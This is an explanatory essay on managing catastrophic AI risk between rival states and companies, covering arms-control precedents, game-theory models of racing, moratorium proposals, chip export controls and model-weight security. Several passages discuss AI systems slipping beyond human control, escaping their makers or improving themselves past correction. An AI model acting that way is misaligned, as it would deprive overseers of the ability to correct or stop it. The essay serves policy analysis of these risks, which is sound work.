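# Managing catastrophic risk in global technology races when it cannot be eliminated

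## What it means to manage a risk instead of solving it

Managing a risk means working continually to make a harm less likely and less damaging when nobody expects it to disappear. Governments manage floods, epidemics and nuclear weapons this way, and researchers increasingly ask whether they can do the same with artificial intelligence (AI). States and companies are competing to build AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, and many analysts doubt that any treaty or technical fix will remove the danger in time. If they are right, the practical question is what rivals who distrust each other can do to make a catastrophe less likely and to survive one if it happens.

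A house shows the difference between removing a danger and managing it. A family that disconnects its gas supply removes the danger of a gas explosion and can stop thinking about it. The risk of fire remains, because cooking, heating and wiring can all start fires and few people would give up all three. So builders follow fire codes, families install alarms, the town pays for a fire brigade even in years with few fires, and owners buy insurance.

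In *Disaster risk reduction*, the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) sets the goal of preventing new risk, reducing existing risk and managing residual risk, which is the risk that remains after counting all the measures in place. According to UNDRR's *Residual risk* (2017), a society that knows some risk remains has to maintain its emergency services and its capacity to recover, along with safety nets and insurance for the people who bear the loss. People also have to decide how much risk may remain. Engineers work to what UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) calls "a chosen tolerated level", which they take from codes based on the known probabilities of the hazard.

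Nuclear weapons are the long-standing example of a catastrophic risk (a chance of harm on a national or global scale, up to human extinction) that states manage but have not removed. Removing it would mean dismantling every warhead. The nuclear powers still hold an estimated 12,187 warheads, about 9,745 of them in stockpiles for potential use, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* (June 2026). The total had fallen slightly in a year, but the institute's director, Karim Haggag, told AFP that nuclear dangers were rising, citing the breakdown of arms control agreements and competition between the great powers. The chance that somebody fires a warhead can evidently rise while the number of warheads falls, and Cold War risk management aimed mostly to lower that chance.

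The comparison with fire fails in an important way because fire officials know roughly how many houses burn each year, and a town survives its mistakes and revises the code. No such record exists for nuclear war, let alone for an AI system that escapes human control, so officials can't use past frequencies to set a tolerable level of risk. They have to rely on judgement, which can change under pressure. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. The paper warns that officials in a race to build AI might accept a double-digit percentage chance of disaster rather than fall behind a rival.

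That pressure defines a technology race, in which rivals gain from developing a technology first and are tempted to skip precautions to do so. Fear of a rival's progress can start a race even if the rival is not yet racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that the story of a race with China is well established in the United States, but they judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

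### Tame and wicked problems

Rittel and Webber (1973), who taught design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that the search for scientific solutions to problems of social policy was bound to fail. Their paper is the classic reply to an engineer who objects that people manage a risk only until somebody finds the solution.

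Rittel and Webber argued that science grew up dealing with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves. These problems are clearly stated, and anyone competent can tell when they have been solved. Most problems of public policy are "wicked", a word they used in something like the sense it has in "vicious circle", with no moral charge. People disagree about what a wicked problem is, because a society with many values has no undisputed standard of the public good. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, not when the problem is solved. Each attempt also changes the situation, so nobody can start again from the same point. A city that builds a motorway in the wrong place has already moved people's homes and jobs by the time it discovers the mistake.

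Later scholars have worried that "wicked" has become a catchword, and some would replace the division between tame and wicked problems with a scale. A scale seems right, since most large problems have tame parts. It would be a mistake, though, to treat success with those parts as success with the whole problem.

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, apply the distinction to AI in this mixed form. A table in their paper splits each area of policy into a tame technical subproblem and a wicked remainder. In the row on compute security, which means control over the specialised chips used to train and run AI, the tame part is to upgrade the chips' firmware so that it can establish where a chip is. The wicked part is to enforce export controls, report suspicious shipments to allies, and verify that owners have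 retired their obsolete chips. Engineers can finish the firmware, but the wicked part continues because smugglers can adapt to it, allies can lose interest, and the next generation of chips brings the same problems back.

Another row covers loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Researchers can develop methods that make today's systems follow instructions and measure whether those methods work. Steering a population of AI systems that are designing their own successors is a different task, because a safeguard that works for one generation may not work for the next. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that control has to be a continual process, and that nobody should wait for a "monolithic airtight solution" that foresees every failure.

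A continual process usually improves because people make mistakes and correct them, as they did with fire codes. Yet the same paper holds that people may get only one chance to keep control of AI that improves itself, and that nobody can rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking the disaster. If so, calling the problem "wicked" explains why a single fix will not be enough, but does not show that constant adjustment will be. People can make timely corrections only to what comes before the point of no return: how fast developers move, how many of them have the means, and how soon somebody notices trouble.

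One can also reach the premise without assuming superintelligence. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND research paper, starts from Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable, however good the safety devices, in high-risk technologies where failures interact in unforeseen ways and the parts are so tightly coupled that operators have no time to respond. Companies are now putting fast, unpredictable AI agents into systems that were already like this. Jackson therefore expects "normal" AI accidents. He compares them to fires, some of which start small and spread while others are large from the outset, and for which a sensible country prepares firebreaks and firefighters. His argument is persuasive for frequent harms from which a society recovers. However, all four of the futures he sketches stop short of human extinction, so the argument lends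 less support to managing a harm that allows no recovery.

### Cooperation between enemies

Cold War arms control is the fullest precedent for managing a danger between rivals. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out its aims, which were to reduce the likelihood of a war that neither side wanted, to limit the war's scope and violence if it occurred, and to reduce the costs and risks of preparing for it.

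None of these aims requires eliminating the weapons. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, kept the threat of retaliation central to security policy and proposed to make it safer, with forces less prone to accident and under less pressure to strike quickly before an enemy destroyed them. He accepted that such measures might involve no literal disarmament, whereas the older disarmament programme had sought to abolish the weapons themselves.

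Schelling argued briefly in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) that enemies have reason to cooperate over the weapons they aim at each other, because military preparations are not a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is always the other's gain. Suppose that two hostile states keep their missiles in the open, so that whichever fires first destroys the other's. Each may then fire merely because it fears that the other is about to, although both would have preferred peace. If both move their missiles to where a first strike cannot reach them, neither has that reason to hurry, and neither has conceded anything in their underlying quarrel.

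Arms control is a form of cooperation between hostile states that does not settle their conflict. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis writes that the field's "fundamental postulate" is that such states almost always share important military interests. A second postulate is that arms control is part of a sound security policy, not an alternative to one. On the assumptions most of these strategists shared, only a world government could eliminate the possibility of war, and they were not proposing one. Jervis notes that some common interest remains even when an adversary is highly aggressive, but good military policy and good arms control then begin to diverge. He also observes that arms control made its greatest progress when the Soviet Union liberalised under Gorbachev, which suggests that political change contributed more than clever design.

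The parties to an agreement may still be competing. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes agreements meant to achieve disarmament or stability from those meant to gain an advantage, and finds that successful ones have usually served several purposes at once. Between the world wars, Britain and the United States used naval arms control to impose on Japan a ten-to-six ratio of naval strength in their favour. A government offered mutual restraint therefore has some reason to ask which side the offer favours.

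Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, gave a mixed verdict on whether Cold War arms control achieved its aims in Arms Control Wonk's *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (2018). He found that the savings were mostly illusory, because treaties tended to set off new spending, partly to win over the senators who had to approve them. The superpowers did avoid war, and Krepon credits both nuclear weapons and arms control. Because the Cold War happened only once, we can't test what would have happened with only one of the two.

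The historian Francis Gavin is more critical in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026). Schelling and Halperin believed that both superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology", so that the weapons might produce a war nobody wanted. Gavin replies that there is little evidence that wars start this way. Most historians now attribute the outbreak of war in 1914 to deliberate political choices and not to mobilisation timetables alone, and the intense naval race between Britain and France in the mid-nineteenth century did not lead to war. Gavin also notes that Schelling, whose arms control proposals were meant to reduce the risk of unwanted war, advised President Kennedy in July 1961 to exploit that risk by planning any nuclear use over Berlin as "a war of nerve", in which a few detonations would signal resolve.

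If Gavin is right, managing a technology carefully is a poor substitute for addressing the political dispute behind it. His objection is strong when the danger is war, but much weaker when the danger is developers losing control of their own AI system, because that can happen without anyone deciding to fight.

### Three dangers

An AI race raises the chance of several kinds of catastrophe, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another.

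Small groups of terrorists or criminals could use AI to do what once took a state, such as engineering a pathogen or disabling a power grid. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the case because the cult's expertise was limited, and a capable AI model could supply more.

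War between rivals is the most familiar danger, but AI changes it. Rendall and colleagues argue that automated warfare leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides may enter a confrontation expecting to win. And a state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead may want to act while it still can. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure and neutralise a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues answer that the fear of losing its deterrent, even if unfounded, could make a state quick to use force.

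Loss of control over AI has no close Cold War counterpart. It could happen gradually, as companies and armies grow so dependent on AI that switching it off would ruin them. It could also happen deliberately, if someone releases an AI agent without safeguards, or by accident, if automated AI research advances faster than the precautions around it. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the least understood of the threats they examine.

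Rendall and colleagues also list being overtaken by a rival as a danger in its own right. It is a danger to the country that falls behind, and fear of it drives the race. But the rival benefits, so the two countries have no common interest in preventing it. They do have a common interest in avoiding a war that ruins both, an AI system that neither can stop, and a terrorist with a new pathogen. Schelling's kind of cooperation is possible only in these cases.

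### What each tool asks of a rival

*Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985) compared three ways to ease an arms race, drawing on races of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that did not end in war. A state can act alone, it can bargain tacitly, with each side responding to the other's conduct without signing anything, or it can negotiate. The tools for an AI race can be ordered similarly, by how much cooperation they need.

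A country can pursue some strategies for managing a risk by itself, including containment and resilience. Containment keeps a dangerous capability in few hands or delays its spread, for instance through export controls on chips. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand, respond to and recover from harm. Jackson argues that whoever builds it also gains a competitive advantage.

Deterrence restrains a rival without its agreement by threatening a response that makes a reckless project not worth starting. In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known proposal for AI, that response is sabotage. The rival still has to understand the threat and believe it.

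Other tools need the rival's consent. Agreed monitoring lets each side check what the other is building instead of guessing from espionage and satellite images. An incident channel is a standing line that governments use to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and it is useless if the other government doesn't answer.

Companies face the same question on a smaller scale. A developer can adopt a safety framework on its own, publishing rules for which safeguards apply at each level of capability, but whether it can keep to those rules depends partly on what its competitors do.

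The tools that need the least cooperation do not fully cover the worst dangers. Containment and resilience work best against small groups and against damage a society can repair. If the worst threat is an accident inside a rival's laboratory, a country acting alone can slow the rival's supply of chips and prepare for the consequences, but to make the people in that laboratory more careful, it has to threaten them or talk to them.

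## Why racing raises the risk, and whether rivals could agree to stop

An agreement to stop racing would make many of these tools unnecessary. Critics argue that no state would keep it, because a state that stopped would give the lead to any rival that continued. Researchers have tested this claim about incentives with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

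### Why competitors cut their own precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended, whatever precautions the other teams took.

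How much a team will risk depends on how much it minds losing. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The team keeps lowering its safety while the gain exceeds this loss, and so do its rivals. They stop at s = μ/(en), where the gain and loss are equal. This is a Nash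 equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone. If μ is at least as large as en, no team gains by reducing safety, so every team chooses complete safety.

When μ is 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) settle on a safety level of one half, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Each then succeeds a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if both had kept to complete safety. If the two become half as hostile (e = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls to zero. With five teams as hostile as the original two, it is 80%.

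Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. In their model, extra teams nearly always increase the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capabilities. In that case, a larger field makes it more likely that a capable and careful team wins. They also found that teams usually take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, so monitoring may not calm a race.

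### The laggard's gamble

Teams in that model choose only once, whereas the two states racing in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) can wait. Each state's technical knowledge rises by chance through three levels, and a state at the top level can use the technology safely. Until then, it decides in each period whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Both states consider a disaster worse than defeat, and the model defines enmity as how much they mind defeat.

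Stafford and colleagues found that states are most reckless in a close race only when enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning with its current technology. Such a laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology might still succeed, the laggard deploys early because it expects to lose otherwise. The danger then falls if it catches up, because it can get the same performance more safely. The leader may also take more risk, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

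They compare this to the end of a footrace. Runners who are level can hope to win honestly and those far behind give up, but a runner who is slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner. On this reasoning, Russia might gamble to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Britain would not. This is a problem for any policy that aims to keep a hostile and capable rival slightly behind.

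Their other surprising finding is that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity (0.3), both states can refrain from using the most powerful version of the technology if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it. Below about 17%, both use it at every stage. Reducing the risk from just over 20% to just under 17% may therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Bitter enemies are less prone to this effect because they were already willing to use the dangerous version. These results are best cases, because the paper reports the least dangerous equilibrium where several were possible.

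### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Neither model includes the option of stopping by agreement. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) gave two states that option in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make its work safe. A state that pauses can still win, though its chances are worse against a rival that races.

The states' choices depend on four quantities. The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing carries no disadvantage, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, so C = 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

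In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The paper bases the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The figure is a rough estimate because the surveys covered how advanced AI might turn out, not how much danger a government adds by racing.

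Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds:

- **Harmony.** Both states pause, because each fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win.
- **Preemption.** Both race, even if they know that a race will probably end badly, because each fears the other's lead more. This is likeliest when they are almost level.
- **Trust.** Each prefers to pause if the other does, and to race if the other races.
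- **Subversion.** The frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give thresholds for two equal states when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). Both race if C is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, whether they race depends on whether they trust each other. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Uncertainty also helps, because a state that doubts whether superintelligence is possible has less reason to race for it.

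Subversion requires a clear gap between the frontrunner and the laggard. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. With C at 2, the frontrunner does best to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to about 38% by racing alone, so it races despite the danger. An appeal to common interest would fail here even though both states agreed on how bad a catastrophe would be.

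### An illustration with simple numbers

A simplified version of such a game, with invented numbers, shows where the thresholds come from. Two equal states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. Each state that races adds an independent 15% chance of catastrophe, which would lower both states' payoffs by C. A state that races alone wins 90% of the time, and if both race or neither does, each wins half the time.

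If one state races, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 85%. If both race, it is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, which leaves a 27.75% chance of catastrophe. State A can therefore expect the following:

| | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | 0.5 | 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15C = 0.085 − 0.15C |
| **State A races** | 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C = 0.765 − 0.15C | 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775C = 0.361 − 0.2775C |

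If B pauses, A gains by racing when 0.765 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which is true when C is below 0.265 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.77. If B races, A gains by racing when 0.361 − 0.2775C is more than 0.085 − 0.15C, which is true when C is below 0.276 ÷ 0.1275, or about 2.17.

When C is below 1.77, A does best by racing, whatever B does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing but both end up worse off than if both had paused. If C is 1, for example, each state can expect about 0.08 if both race and 0.5 if both pause. When C is above 2.17, A does best by pausing, whatever B does. A's choice depends on what it expects B to do only when C is between 1.77 and 2.17.

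In that middle range, each state needs less confidence that the other will pause as the catastrophe gets worse. If C is 1.8, pausing makes sense for A only if it is at least 90% confident that B will pause too. That threshold falls to 38% when C is 2.0 and to about 15% when C is 2.1.

Some leaders may fall below even a threshold near 2, because C measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. A leader who thinks domination by a rival would be as bad as annihilation puts C near zero. Leaders may also doubt the 15%. If they believe that each racing state adds only a 5% risk, the thresholds rise to 7.1 and 7.5. Disagreement about the size of the danger can therefore matter more than any lack of trust.

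The middle range is much narrower in the illustration than in Roussel and colleagues' model because only the winner's precautions count in theirs. A state that drops out of a race between equals in their model reduces the total danger only from 15% to about 12%, so it gives up most of its chance of winning for little added safety. In the illustration, dropping out almost halves the danger.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses an extreme version of this logic to conclude that rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. Everyone suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so it cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting the rival move first. Whether this cancellation is realistic depends on how much danger one more project adds to a world that already has one. If projects can fail in different ways, each adds a good deal of danger.

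These are all single decisions, but real developers can speed up and slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances steadily but more slowly than AI can. The firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one is ahead of what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, they race, and when it is high, they hold back without any government telling them to. In between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. The firms in this model care only about their lost profits, so the result may understate how much restraint is possible among people who also care about others.

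So the critics' argument holds for only part of the range. Whether racing is in a state's interest depends on how likely leaders think a catastrophe is, how bad they think it would be compared with defeat, and whether the laggard still sees a chance of winning.

### The dispute over a moratorium

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supported it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the institute, cite polling in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

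In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that governments should halt the work worldwide. If they are right, no state gains anything by racing. But a state would gain little by stopping alone, since a rival's project would still kill its people. States would therefore need a treaty and a means of enforcing it.

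The most prominent diplomatic proposal is much more modest. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither speech, as reported, called for a halt. Guterres evidently thought states might agree on how to manage the danger before they could agree to give up the technology.

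Opponents of a moratorium mostly object that it would not hold. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is a good objection to stopping alone, but the *Statement's* supporters want everyone to stop. Critics of a mutual halt have to show that China would cheat, or that nobody could tell whether it had.

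AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power could also provoke an attack before it was finished, escape its makers, or give whoever controlled it unlimited power at home. The same power that makes states want such a system therefore gives them reason to fear building it. States that recognize this need only enough verification to stay fairly confident in each other. According to the article, intelligence agencies could probably spot the huge computing clusters and power supplies that a project would need.

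The illustration's arithmetic supports the point about imperfect verification, at least for states that already fear a catastrophe enough. The claim about detection is less secure. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the intrusive monitoring an agreement requires. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, without a conspicuous cluster to detect.

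That last difficulty limits what a moratorium could achieve. States that signed one would have to keep checking each other for as long as the technology remained dangerous, while the number of places to check increased. A moratorium would slow the most dangerous work, perhaps for long enough to make it safe, but it would not end the need to manage the risk.

Some industry leaders now propose a middle course. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics suspect that government intervention would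 mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### Whether there is a race at all

All these models assume that somebody can win. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, 2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, disputes this. It argues that AI development has no finish line like the Moon landing that ended the space race, and that a lead gives only a temporary advantage unless the leader uses it to conquer or permanently disable its rival.

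Arbel and Tokson add that a leader's progress helps its pursuers. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have stayed in few hands for decades because they depend on factories and skills that rivals cannot easily copy. They also concede that AI able to improve itself might give a lasting lead, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow that improvement. This exception matters because self-improving AI is what most worries both people who want to win the race and people who want to stop it.

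In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. A state that races alone gets 4, two that hold back get 3 each, two that race get 2 each, and one that holds back alone gets 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3, because a modest lead may not allow one state to dominate another and spies can steal the trained model. With these values, a state no longer gains by racing when its rival holds back.

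The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the conclusion depends on two of those outcomes being ranked equally. A government slightly more optimistic about the benefits of leading would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They argue that no state can be certain of this, because its own conduct affects what its rival does.

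This is the security dilemma, a long-standing idea in international relations. One state takes steps to protect itself, another sees them as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less secure. A government that speeds up its AI programme because it fears China gives China a reason to speed up, and can then point to the Chinese response as proof that it was right. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race in this way creates the competition it is supposed to describe.

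The evidence that the superpowers are racing is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers were publishing many leading models for anyone to download. None of this resembles the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues add that the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be surprising if it were determined to win.

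Armstrong's model applies to any competitors who would rather win than lose, so AI companies are under pressure to cut corners whether or not their governments are racing. The absence of a full race between states still matters for diplomacy, because it is easier not to start a race than to stop one.

### How leaders see the danger

The decision to race depends on what leaders believe, so a change in their beliefs could change the kind of game they are in. Roussel and colleagues argue that such a change is under way. They point to a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, to President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and to the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year. By May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

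Most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration, which took the United States in the opposite direction. Arbel and Tokson note that President Trump rescinded Biden's order as one of his first acts in office and later issued a plan called "Winning the Race". His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what people intend. He is plainly saying that C is below the threshold. In September 2026, as some company leaders were asking for a slowdown, Trump gathered several top executives to sign an agreement that, according to The Brussels Times, relied mainly on self-regulation.

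China's state press has carried a more cautious message. *Superintelligence development* (2026), an opinion article in China Daily, argued in February that it is better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible disaster, and that the countries with the most advanced AI bear the greatest responsibility. It also recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative to other countries.

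A newspaper article is better evidence of what the Chinese authorities allow in print than of what they will give up. It doesn't commit the government to anything, and a suspicious American official could read it as an attempt by the trailing country to slow down the leader. But it does show that people in China can call for restraint in the official press. This matters because, in a game of trust, each side's willingness to pause depends on believing that the other side also fears a catastrophe.

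## Keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands

A government that cannot count on a rival's restraint can still try to limit what the rival, or a terrorist, is able to use. Building a dangerous AI system requires chips to train it on and the know-how to do the training. Someone who lacks either can try to obtain the weights of an existing model, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, or, failing that, use the model as a customer. Governments and companies restrict chips, know-how, weights and access, but some people get around each of these restrictions.

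Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, doubts that such restrictions can hold for long. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he argues that useful technologies have almost always spread, because demand for them grows as they become cheaper. Yet he also holds that AI and synthetic biology are too dangerous to spread unchecked, so containment must be possible even though history suggests it is not. But the need for containment does not show that anyone can achieve it. Suleyman more modestly proposes using the few choke points in the supply of technology to gain time. This proposal is easier to test, because researchers can measure how much time the restrictions gain.

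### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than people once feared. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear states might grow greatly within a decade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, estimates that about 40 countries are able to build the weapons but only nine have done so.

They give part of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised in return to share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps members run their nuclear programmes safely and inspects those programmes to check that nobody diverts material to a bomb.

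Scholars dispute how much this bargain achieved. Stafford and Trager believe that help with nuclear energy was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without nuclear weapons. They also credit alliances, which gave some states the protection of an ally's arsenal. They acknowledge the concern that civilian assistance encouraged the spread of weapons technology.

Physics made nuclear inspection easier. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large and costly plant. Inspectors can weigh and seal the material and notice when some is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues see AI chips as the nearest equivalent, since chips are also physical objects that states can track. But ordinary companies buy AI chips in huge numbers, whereas few people outside governments have any use for weapons-grade uranium.

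A finished AI model is even harder to contain. Unlike a stolen warhead, a stolen model can be copied for any number of people. A model with 3 trillion parameters, about the size of the largest Chinese ones, would fit on one or two portable drives.

### Chips

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It can do this because the supply chain runs through a few friendly countries. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips.

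The US Commerce Department decides which chips need an export licence, and it has changed the rules repeatedly. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the first rules with slower versions that just met the limits, and a year later the department tightened them. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of one such chip, the H20, then allowed them again within months. That December President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, but he kept the ban on Nvidia's newest generation.

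Smugglers get around the rules by buying chips through front companies in other countries. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, but the figure is very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, of using banned Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres without importing anything. Chips that report their own location would make smuggling harder but would not prevent this renting.

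Despite the leaks, China probably has much less computing power than it would have had without the controls. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones anyway, so the controls cannot explain the whole difference. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

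Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders despite chip controls. A shortage of chips probably limits how many experiments a country's researchers can run and how many copies of a model it can operate more than it limits the best model the country can train. The computing power needed for a given ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year. So chip controls can delay a country in reaching a new capability, but they do little to contain that capability once it no longer needs much computing power.

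### Weights and know-how

Developers guard the weights of their best models because a thief would get a trained model without paying to train it. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to attack the weights and defined five levels of security. The lowest keeps out amateurs, and the highest would withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level.

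Hendrycks and colleagues class patching known flaws in a developer's computers as a tame problem, but insiders are a wicked one. A laboratory must trust many people to do its research, and some of them might leak the model weights out of conviction. Strict security slows the work, and a company that is racing will be reluctant to accept the delay.

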